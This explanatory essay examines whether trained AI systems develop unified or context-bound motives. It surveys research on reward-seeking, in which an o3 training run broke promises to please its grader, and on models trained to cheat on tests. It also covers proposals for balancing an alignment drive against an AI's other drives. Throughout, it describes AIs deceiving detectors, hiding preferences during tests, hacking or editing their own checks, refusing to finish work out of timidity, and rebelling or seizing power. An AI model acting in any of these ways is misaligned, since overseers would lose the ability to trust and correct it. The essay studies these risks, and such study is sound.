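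This is unsurprising, because the needs start with a total of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and every later rise in need subtracts from the reward. An agent can therefore collect at most 0.75 from them in an episode, and one press at the start earns all of it. Limiting the reward removes the incentive to keep accumulating it, but not the incentive to take the shortcut. A separate learner for each need would not help either, because all three would give the reset action a high value.

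## What trained AI models show about unified and context-bound goals

The simulated animals had at most a handful of needs, which their programmers chose. Language models have learned from many more kinds of reward, but they are weak evidence about innate drives. A model that expresses a want may be imitating the people who wrote its training text, and nothing in it corresponds to hunger or loneliness.

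The reinforcement learning that follows is more informative. Developers train a single network on many tasks, and a grader, usually a program or another AI model, scores each attempt. One grader may run code to see whether it works, another may check the answer to a sum, and a third may estimate whether a person would like the reply. Like the animal that learned to prefer food in the woods and water by the river, the network could acquire a separate motivation in each setting, or one that earns reward in all of them.

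This is still only a partial test, because hunger and thirst compete at the same moment, whereas a model is usually scored by one grader at a time. All the scores also train the same network, so we can't learn from language models what happens when separate learners have separate teaching signals.

### Do a model's choices fit one utility function?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain all the choices.

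A model's choices may not fit any set of utilities. Suppose a model picks a new library over a new bridge in 90% of trials, and the bridge over a new park in 90%. If the three utilities are equally uncertain, the model should pick the library over the park about 99% of the time. If it picks the library only half the time, the utilities describe it badly. Gambles provide another check, because an agent with a utility function should value a coin flip between an outcome worth 10 and one worth 0 at 5.

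More capable models appeared to have more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in large models without anyone programming them, and that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it.

Coherence arguments predict a trend like this for agents that lose things by being inconsistent, but nobody was trading with these models, so they had nothing to lose that way. More capable models may give more consistent answers to all kinds of questions, including those about their preferences. The method also can't detect the preferential gaps that Thornley describes, because the model has to pick one of the two outcomes even if it prefers neither.

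An essay in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter goes further and argues that "values" may be a misleading metaphor for what these tests measure. Models may recognise a test or say what they expect the questioner to like, and their behaviour depends so heavily on context that simple dilemmas poorly predict what they will do in real use.

Changes in wording create a similar problem. Suppose a model chooses the library over the bridge in 90% of trials when asked which it prefers, but in only 10% when asked which a city should build. The average is 50%, which looks like indifference, although the model has a firm preference under each wording. A researcher who used only one wording might find a perfectly consistent ranking and miss that the other wording produces a different one. To show that a model has one set of goals, researchers would need to fit its utilities separately in several realistic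 settings and check that they match.

### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

Another way to look for a unified goal is to ask whether a model's mistakes all point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their average. The researchers' main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

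On a coding task with two tests, one model might always pass the first test and always fail the second, while another passes each test half the time. Both score 50% on average. The first model's error-incoherence is 0. The second model averages 0.5 on each test, 0.5 short of the target, so its bias² is 0.25. Its variance is also 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions on topics such as being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

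Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty could have explained this. The researchers therefore also compared answers to the same question with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. Those with longer reasoning were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence, but the effect was much smaller.

On easy questions, Qwen3 models' errors became more coherent as model size increased, up to 32 billion parameters. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. This difference between easy and hard questions may be why the results seem to conflict with *Utility Engineering*. Its choices between two short descriptions are closer to easy questions than to long software repairs, and a model could have steady preferences about hypothetical outcomes while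 behaving erratically during a long task.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure is weaker evidence for this than it might seem. A test that a model passes nine times in ten has an error of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence (variance divided by error) is 0.9. Training that removes the consistent mistakes first will therefore raise the measure, even if the model's answers vary no more than before. This can't explain the difference between longer and shorter answers, which were similarly accurate, but it might explain part of the effect of model size on hard questions.

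Bias and variance also depend on the target the researchers chose. An agent that always wanted to finish with as little work as possible might take a different shortcut on each attempt. Its failures would count mostly as variance, even though it had a single goal. The models are from 2025, and agents now complete much longer tasks, so the finding about length needs retesting on current systems.

### Learning to please the grader

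A model whose goal was to get high scores for their own sake could pursue that goal in every task. It would be hard to detect, because as long as the grader rewarded good work, it would behave just like a model whose goal was to do the job well. In a well-known example of the general problem, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

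Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. Some preferences were arbitrary, such as whether code should use for-loops or list comprehensions, two ways of writing the same operation. If each copy then does what it believes its grader likes, the belief is causing the behaviour. The researchers didn't put these claims in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve them there or recognise a test.

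They applied this method to successive stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that concentrated on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke it:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
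|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. At the late stage, the model often wrote its reasoning about the conflict and then sided with the grader. Without any documents, it broke the promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. The documents probably also made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets reduced promise-breaking at the early stage.

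The preference for the grader also grew, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. The effect of documents that set users against the company's leadership, without mentioning the grader, changed comparatively little during training, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to invented documents. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

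These results suggest that reward from many tasks can produce a general motivation, since the same kind of belief influenced behavior involving both for-loops and broken promises, which are unrelated. But the growth was stronger in some evaluations than in others. A model might rely on habits that please users in ordinary conversation, then reason about graders in an agentic task that resembles its training. Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking relative to a particular range of situations, rather than as something a model either has or lacks.

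In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) also tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. One small replication attempt on a different model does not refute the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on top of a language model makes it seek reward.

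### Why varied training may favour one general motive

A theory of how traits spread during training could explain the difference between such models. *Selection and Covariance*, the 1970 paper in which George Price introduced an equation for changes in gene frequency, offers a starting point. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies that equation to language models, treating a model's possible answers as a population in which high-scoring answers become more common. In its simplest form,

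change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user. Those answers earn an average reward of 0.75 and the rest earn 0.5, so the overall average reward is 0.6. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.06. Dividing that by the overall average reward gives 0.1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 40% to 50%.

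A model might learn to flatter users even if the grader only checks sums, because the careful answers may also happen to be the flattering ones. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* calls such traits hitchhikers and describes them as another way a model could become misaligned. If this is right, an AI's designers could not use a list of its reward signals to predict what it will come to want.

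Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that earns reward in that round. Each setting has its own habit, such as editing code until the tests pass, which starts with a weight of 1 and grows only in that setting. The strategy of working out what the grader wants starts with a weight of 0.001, but it earns reward in every setting, so it grows in every round.

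| Number of settings | Rounds in each | Final weight of each local habit | Final weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,049 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 1,049 |

With one setting, the local habit keeps its thousandfold lead. With two, the strategies are about equal, and with ten, reward-seeking dominates in every setting. If reward-seeking had started a hundred times rarer, its final weight would be only about 10. It would then lose to the local habits in five settings, which each reach a weight of 16, but still beat those in ten. *Physics of RL* reports the same relationship in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking win even from a very low starting probability.

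Even if shard theory is right about how motivations form, this challenges the hope that many reward signals would give an AI many local motives. If the total amount of experience is fixed, each extra kind of situation leaves less practice for each local motive, but no less for a motive that helps in every situation.

The argument assumes that reward-seeking earns as much reward as the local habit, but guessing what a grader wants takes effort and can go wrong. It also assumes that local habits don't transfer, but a habit of testing code probably helps with many kinds of programming. Variety also favours many general strategies that aren't sinister, such as reasoning carefully or trying to do what the developers intended. The theory therefore predicts that general strategies will spread, but not which of them will prevail.

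Which strategy comes to dominate may depend on the model's initial tendencies. Geodesic, a research group that studies models just before heavy reinforcement learning, uses a toy model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a strategy that is common at the outset has an advantage. If a language model already tends to do what its developers intend, reward could strengthen that tendency before reward-seeking becomes common. But once reward-seeking is common, Højmark and colleagues think that more varied training may not remove it, because a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what its graders like gets as much reward as a well-intentioned model.

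### Motives that depend on the setting

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues for describing language models by their cognitive patterns rather than by a single goal. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. For example, an AI might have a pattern that makes it pick up rubbish when it sees some nearby. Training gives each pattern more or less influence. This view is close to shard theory, but it also allows for a reward-seeking pattern that is active in almost every context. Whether an AI has unified motives then depends on how widely each pattern applies.

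Motives can also change during a task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) studies how agents that work for long periods without supervision can gradually depart from the objective a person gave them, through changes that may each be small enough to miss. This drift could mean that a different motive has taken over, or only that the model has started copying its own earlier actions, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspected in their balancing tasks.

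A motive can also be the same in every context without giving an AI one lasting goal. Many copies of a language model can run at once, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a copy that seeks reward may care only about the reward for its own current actions. The copies would then all want reward without sharing a goal, much as hungry people each want food for themselves. Redwood Research considers such systems notably safer than an AI whose unified motives require control of all the world's resources, and many of them would settle for modest concessions. It still expects them to pose an enormous risk if they become vastly more capable than people.

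### What would carry over to a brain-like AI

Selection should work the same way in any learner that strengthens whatever preceded reward. A brain-like AI with drives for food, warmth and company, or their artificial equivalents, would face many different situations, and anything that served all its drives would be strengthened in all of them. Money and status are examples in people, as Cannell's argument about empowerment would suggest. The general motive in a brain-like AI might therefore be a desire for resources or influence instead of reward itself, and adding more drives could strengthen it.

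A language model is trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, so it already has the concepts it needs to seek reward. A brain-like AI that learned from scratch would form its early motivations without those concepts, as the baby who came to want juice did, so its local motives might develop long before any desire for reward. It could still come to want reward once it learned about its reward code.

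A brain-like AI would also keep learning throughout one continuous life. If it came to seek reward, its value function would count reward from later tasks as well as the current task, so it would have more reason than a single copy of a chatbot to protect its future. Drives, unlike a grader's approval, fade once satisfied, which might limit how much reward it could seek. But the simulated agents that learned to reset their own needs had limited drives too.

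The preference tests and error measurements would transfer least well to brain-like AI, because much of what they detect may come from imitating text. The method of Højmark and colleagues would transfer more easily. Researchers could give two copies of a brain-like agent opposite beliefs about what its reward code rewards, leave the code unchanged, and put both copies in new kinds of situations. An agent that wanted juice would keep choosing juice whatever it believed about the code, while an agent that wanted reward would choose whatever it believed the code rewarded.

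## Proposals for weighting an alignment drive against other drives

If reward code shapes what a brain-like AI comes to want, its programmers have to decide which drives to write into that code and how strong to make each one. An alignment drive is any drive meant to keep the AI honest, kind or willing to accept correction. It would have to compete with the AI's other drives, and the programmers can't leave all of those out, because the AI may need some of them to learn anything useful.

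### Drives an AI may need in order to learn

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes assumes that a brain-like AI will not work without a curiosity drive. As in his discussion with Cannell, he suspects that the AI would also need an innate pull towards people, language and technology. His evidence for such a pull in people includes Morton and Johnson's 1991 work on a brainstem mechanism that forces newborns to attend to faces.

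Byrnes thinks an AI could be capable without social instincts, partly because he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well and says they understood science and language and carried out elaborate plans. He therefore expects programmers to build the drives that make an AI capable, add a reward that suits their purpose, such as one for increasing a bank balance, and think about kindness later. In his view, the bank balance reward would work well until the AI was clever enough to hack into the bank.

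Curiosity is dangerous for a similar reason. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines an AI so interested in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity to make room for computers that calculate more of them.

But he thinks programmers could eventually switch the curiosity drive off. An AI that knows nothing can't see why exploring would be useful, so it needs a reward for exploring. Once it knows a lot and wants to invent a better solar cell, it will look for new information because experience has taught it that this helps. Switching curiosity off should then make it more capable, since it would stop spending time on unrelated puzzles. Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird supports this, because it no longer needed a reward for novelty once it could plan eight steps ahead.

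It is hard to know when to remove curiosity. Programmers might have to train many copies, remove it at a different point in each and compare the results. They usually fix a badly behaved learner through similar trial and error, by watching it, turning it off, editing the reward and training it again. This method stops working when the AI can foresee the correction and plan around it.

Suppose the programmers remove curiosity from copies of the AI after one, two, four or eight months. The one-month copy may be harmless because it is not very capable. The eight-month copy may be capable enough to work out the test's purpose and hide how much it still cares about π. The results would then be least reliable for the more capable copies, which most need testing. Removing the reward also might not remove the desire, at least not quickly, since rats with enough practice kept pressing a lever for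 food they no longer valued. Byrnes says he has no great answer to this problem.

### Sympathy and approval

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, July 2026) proposes two candidates for an alignment drive, both of which Byrnes thinks evolution gave people. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is feeling good and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people disown some of their wants.

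In his theory, both rewards reverse for enemies, so people enjoy seeing them suffer and want to pick fights with them. He would leave spite out of an AI by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting so that everyone counts as a friend. An AI without spite could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But he thinks people understand one another's feelings partly by briefly simulating them, so an AI that had never felt spite might misread people who feel it.

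With Sympathy Reward alone, an AI would want people to feel pleasure and would not care how. Byrnes thinks a very powerful AI like this might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with matter that feels bliss. Approval Reward should push against this, because it leads people to take pride in being helpful and in respecting what others want, including a wish not to be made happy by force.

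Approval Reward on its own could also go badly wrong by making an AI crave status. An AI that mainly wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

Whether Approval Reward leads to honesty or to showing off may depend on how the AI's pride forms. In Byrnes's example, Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because the people he admires love wine. Or he might love wine first, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feel proud of being someone they would admire.

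Programmers could imitate the first route by making the AI want the approval of someone they choose, say a man named Hugh. But Hugh would also approve on occasions that didn't involve honesty, so the AI would probably learn to seek his approval by any means. Byrnes also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

He prefers to start from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which he thinks could grow into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. If he is right, a drive that makes an AI capable could also help to align it. He explains his own scrupulousness about honesty this way, and admits that he may like the idea because it is familiar. He concedes that nobody who knew only about algorithms would propose such a roundabout scheme. One voice in his notes compares it to a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device for a simple job.

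Approval Reward also depends on existing norms. In a comment on *Social drives 2*, a reader argued that Approval Reward can keep people enforcing a norm, but that some other motive must have led them to start. Byrnes answered with a two-step model in which social patterns first arise from non-social causes. An AI with this drive might therefore adopt whatever norms are already held by the people whose approval it seeks, good or bad.

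Both drives would also have to apply to the right beings. If the AI's sympathy covered too few, it might care about people as little as people care about bacteria, and if it covered too many, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Sympathy also gives a reason to look away from someone's suffering, because thinking about it is unpleasant. Byrnes believes people constantly and unknowingly choose whether to look away, partly according to which option feels better.

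### Whether desires about outcomes win in the end

An AI with both drives would want certain outcomes, such as people being happy, and would also want to be a certain sort of agent. Byrnes is unsure whether the second kind of desire would last, and sets out his doubts as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist argues that honesty depends on the risk of being found out. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A far more capable AI could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, so nothing would hold it back. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they can't hope to deceive or brainwash. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he will happily annoy people when he is sure he is right. The optimist concludes that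 pride in honesty matters more to Byrnes than the risk of exposure.

The pessimist answers that people start to behave erratically or badly when they lose all social contact or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is not much evidence, and he still depended on other people in ways that a very powerful AI would not.

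The pessimist argues that even sincere pride might lose in the long run. An AI that wanted both universal bliss and to follow social norms could shift the norms a little at a time, without ever breaking one, until they permitted the heroin drips. The optimist thinks the AI's proud side would notice the pattern and object. The pessimist replies that nobody has to intend such a change, since human culture has drifted a long way with hardly any forethought. The optimist says culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, while a single dominant AI could plan ahead.

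The pessimist now accuses the optimist of inconsistency. Pride was supposed to be safe because it isn't about outcomes, but now it has to extend to the distant future. The optimist's best answer is that people see their lives as stories that include both behaving well today and helping to bring about a good future. The pessimist replies that the two will still conflict at times, and that nothing guarantees the future will matter enough in the story. The optimist agrees, but says that a plan that might work is better than no plan.

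The optimist then goes further and argues that there should be a range of strengths at which Sympathy Reward matters without overriding everything else. If it were extremely strong, the AI would force bliss on everyone, and if it were extremely weak, it would have no effect. The pessimist more or less accepts this but notes that nobody knows where the range is. Byrnes thinks the problem can be solved in principle but could easily go unsolved in practice.

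The argument for a middle range is weaker than it sounds. Suppose an AI can force bliss on people, help them in ordinary ways, or leave them alone. Forced bliss scores 10 for sympathy and 0 for pride, helping scores 5 and 6, and leaving them alone scores 0 and 8. The AI picks the option with the highest total after multiplying the sympathy score by the strength of that drive. At a strength of 0.3, leaving them alone wins with 8, against 7.5 for helping. At 1, helping wins with 11, against 10 for forced bliss. At 2, forced bliss wins with 20, against 16 for helping. Helping wins at any strength between 0.4 and 1.2.

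Suppose ordinary help scores only 3 for pride, perhaps because it involves more interference. Then the AI doesn't help at any strength. It leaves people alone below a strength of 0.8 and forces bliss on them above it. So whether a middle range exists depends on the AI's options, which will change as it becomes more capable.

### When a fixed weight stops working

The same problem affects any alignment drive that the AI adds to its other drives at a fixed weight. Suppose a brain-like AI gives each plan a score for task performance and a score for alignment, which it bases on a signal that tracks honesty imperfectly. The total is the task score plus the alignment score times its weight. An honest plan scores 4 for the task and 6 for alignment, while a deceptive plan scores 10 and 3. At a weight of 1, the deceptive plan scores higher, 13 to 10. The programmers notice and raise the weight to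 3, and the honest plan then scores higher, 22 to 19.

Later the AI thinks of a cleverer plan. It scores 20 for the task and, because its deception is subtle, the signal gives it 5.5 for alignment. Its total of 20 + 3 × 5.5 = 36.5 easily beats the honest plan. The weight would have to exceed 32 for the honest plan to win again. But with a high weight, the AI may prefer a timid plan, such as asking permission for everything and finishing nothing, which scores 0 for the task and 6.2 for alignment.

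| Plan | Task | Alignment | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 3 | Total at weight 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 202 |
| Deceptive | 10 | 3 | 13 | 19 | 109 |
| Cleverer deception | 20 | 5.5 | 25.5 | 36.5 | 201.5 |
| Timid | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 18.6 | 204.6 |

The honest plan scores higher than the timid one only at weights below 20, and higher than the cleverer deception only at weights above 32, so no weight makes it the best of the four plans. The programmers tuned the weight correctly for the plans the AI could think of at the time, but no weight would have worked once it thought of the later ones. This is a case of Goodhart's law, and improving the signal would help more than increasing its weight.

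### How human-like the drive has to be

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, describes two problems with giving an AI a long-term goal and a rule against lying. The AI may find a harmful plan that technically avoids lying, a problem AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. The rule's weight is also hard to set, because the AI breaks the rule under pressure if the weight is too low and becomes too cautious to be useful if it is too high. He thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea, so the weight has to be finite and between these extremes.

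Carlsmith is still more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that current methods will produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives that will lead to catastrophe. He accepts that the drives may well be strange. He thinks this would be fatal in an AI that reshapes the whole future to suit its wants, because even a small error in those wants could make the result worthless to people. In his view, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can tolerate more error.

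He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Honest people also disagree about unusual cases, and we still trust them in most new situations. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably even if it doesn't represent them as people do. Searching for the image it rates as most cat-like would be a harder test, because the search would favour images where its concept of a cat is wrong.

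On this view, honesty should work as a filter that rejects bad plans, rather than as a score added to the task score. In the example, a filter that rejected every plan with an alignment score below 5.8 would block the cleverer deception even if its task score were 2,000. It would also allow the honest plan, which the fixed weight could never select. But it would fail if the AI found a deception that scored 5.9, so an AI that keeps searching for better plans could find a way past a filter too.

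Carlsmith relies on other safeguards to limit that pressure. In his account, whether an AI tries to seize power depends on how content it is with the best permitted option, how much it dislikes the methods it would have to use, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants power. Developers can also restrict its opportunities. He is hopeful mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make later ones safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives in AIs smarter than people. He wrote the essay shortly before he took a job at the AI company Anthropic.

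Part of his optimism doesn't apply to brain-like AI. He points out that today's models learn human concepts such as honesty from text very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. A brain-like AI would form its first wants without these concepts.

### Separate signals for planning and speaking

Byrnes proposes another way to avoid a single sum. Modelled on his songbird, it uses a separate signal for honest communication to train the part of an AI that chooses words. In the example, that part would receive only the alignment scores, so it would prefer the honest words by 6 to 5.5 however valuable the task became.

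But the planning part would still aim for the 20. It could look for a plan that needs no lies, or try to hack into the speaking part. Byrnes compares the arrangement to a robot working under a separate inspection system. The programmers could let the planning part see how the speaking part works, but he prefers strong barriers that would make finding out a difficult hacking project.

Parts with different aims don't always conflict. A person can enjoy playing against a chess program without wishing it cared about world peace. Byrnes adds that he would feel differently if the program could pursue its aims with unlimited power, as a planning part might one day be able to.

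One reader thought that evolution could use this kind of trick but human designers could not. Evolution can try millions of birds and adjust the strength of each desire until the result usually works, as long as the environment stays much the same. An AI's surroundings would change quickly, its parts might improve at different rates, and it might be able to modify itself. People already struggle in an environment only moderately different from the one they evolved in, and some freeze their credit cards in ice to stop themselves from spending. Byrnes replied that the reader might be right, but that nobody knows an easy route to safe AI. He would want rigorous reasoning, testing and several more layers of protection before trusting any design.

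The objection also applies to the weight on sympathy and the date for switching off curiosity. It is worse for AI than the number of trials suggests, because a bird with badly balanced desires dies without harming the others, whereas one failed trial with a very powerful AI could prevent any more trials.

### Control loops that raise and lower drives

Programmers could let the weight on an alignment drive change as hunger does, instead of fixing it. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge compares bodily needs to engineers' control loops, which measure how far something has moved from its target and push it back. He argues that a few simple loops in the hypothalamus redirect a large and powerful cortex many times a day, so learners that accept frequent changes to their goals must be possible.

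Programmers could build more elaborate loops around an AI to correct a badly written reward while the AI is running, limit how hard it pursues any goal, or stop it from acting when it is very unsure what its reward is. For this to work, the AI must be able to change its behaviour as soon as the weights on its drives change, without retraining. The reward-bases model of Millidge and colleagues offers one way to do this. Millidge has since come to favour a method that Emo Todorov and others developed between about 2007 and 2012, which lets a learner combine behaviours learned for separate goals into the best behaviour for the combined goal. The method is exact only for a restricted class of problems. Millidge suspects that large neural networks come close enough for it to be useful, but calls the evidence at that scale speculative.

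A loop would also help with the deceptive plan. Suppose the weight on alignment starts at 1 and, after each choice, rises by the amount the chosen plan's alignment score falls below 6. The AI first picks the deceptive plan, which scores 3, so the weight rises to 4 and the AI picks the honest plan next time. Then the cleverer plan appears, with a score of 5.5, and the AI would have to carry it out 57 times before the weight passed 32. Hunger can work this way because one missed meal does little damage, but one successful deception might put an AI beyond correction.

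A loop also works only if the AI leaves it alone. Millidge notes that people rarely fight their own loops directly, although some people with bulimia vomit after eating, which lets them satisfy some of their hunger while absorbing few calories. He thinks many people would remove the loops that bring their mood back to normal if they could, so that they could feel pleasure without building up tolerance. An AI that could edit its own code could remove its loops.

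### Drives that fade when satisfied

Programmers could also weaken the drives that compete with alignment. If the AI's task score were capped at 5, then at a weight of 3 the cleverer plan would total 21.5 and the honest plan would total 22, so the AI would choose the honest plan. But the cap only works below 5.5, and an AI with such a low cap would have little reason to do the task well. Limited needs also don't prevent cheating, since the simulated agents that could reset their own needs learned to do so.

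*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends a gentler approach for wants that developers never meant to create, such as wanting a high score from a grader. Developers will need AI to do safety research that they can't fully check, and an AI with unsatisfied wants may be tempted to cheat, much as a hungry dog that obeys its trainer for treats wanders off if it finds a spilled bag of food. The post suggests that when such wants are easy to satisfy, developers give the AI nearly all of what it wants as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work.

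Such an AI would try to take over only if it thought its chance of success was higher than roughly the chance that the developers would keep their promise. To find out what it wants, developers would offer it choices on real tasks and deliver what it chose. The post's author tried this twice with Claude 4.6 Opus. In one attempt, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 if it completed the task. In the other, it denied having any preference between the options. Two attempts are weak evidence of what the model wants, especially since its reasoning suggested that it saw such wants as shameful.

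Satisfying one drive also leaves an AI motivated by the others. If 90% of its motivation came from wanting high scores and 10% from wanting power, giving it the scores would leave it mostly wanting power, though it would still fear losing the scores. Training may also have balanced the drives against one another, so that removing one makes the AI lazy. According to the post, the method will likely fail once AI becomes vastly more powerful than people.

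A commenter on Byrnes's July 2026 notes made a related case for risk-averse AI, citing a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would prefer a small, guaranteed payment to a gamble on ruling the world. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical in which people ask an AI to help stop a rival AI that would destroy everyone. If the AI rebels, it has a 50% chance of ruling the universe and a 50% chance of being destroyed. If it gives honest advice, it survives and earns $500 only if people believe the advice. Honest advice is therefore worse for the AI than rebellion unless people are more than 50% likely to believe it, however much the AI dislikes risk. The AI could also earn a guaranteed $500 today by telling people what they want to hear.

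The commenter answered that people could let the AI act without having to persuade them first, which would make cooperation almost sure to succeed. Byrnes objected that an AI with that much freedom would no longer need to rebel, because nothing would stop it from escaping. They did not reach agreement. The commenter accepted that Byrnes had found a real flaw, but thought it mattered only if protecting the world from a hostile AI is very hard even for another AI that is free to act.

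### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Almost every reward that AI researchers use depends on what the learner does or on what happens in the world. Byrnes thinks such rewards always lead to a badly misaligned brain-like AI, because a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying look the same from outside. In *The technical alignment problem* he says the only hope is rewards that also depend on what the AI is thinking. Curiosity is already a reward of this kind, since it depends on what the AI knows and expects. So are Sympathy and Approval Reward, which respond to the belief that someone is happy or impressed.

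In the example, such a reward could give the cleverer plan a low alignment score because the AI was thinking about misleading people, even if its words looked honest. To build the reward, programmers would need to know which patterns inside the AI represent a person's feelings. Byrnes leans towards showing the AI many videos of people, then searching its model of the world for concepts that match human emotions and labelling them. The videos could train sympathy, but approval would require live conversation, in which someone sets the AI a problem and is pleased when it solves it.

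The main objection, which Yudkowsky raised in 2022, is that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. Byrnes accepts that many plans of this kind would fail for such reasons. He also describes a dilemma about whether to keep training the AI's reactions on fresh labels. If programmers continue, new technology will eventually create cases in which the labels are wrong, and the AI will learn those mistakes. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they did. He mostly favours continuing, since people's own values keep changing too, and hopes that an AI with good enough values would take care to preserve them.
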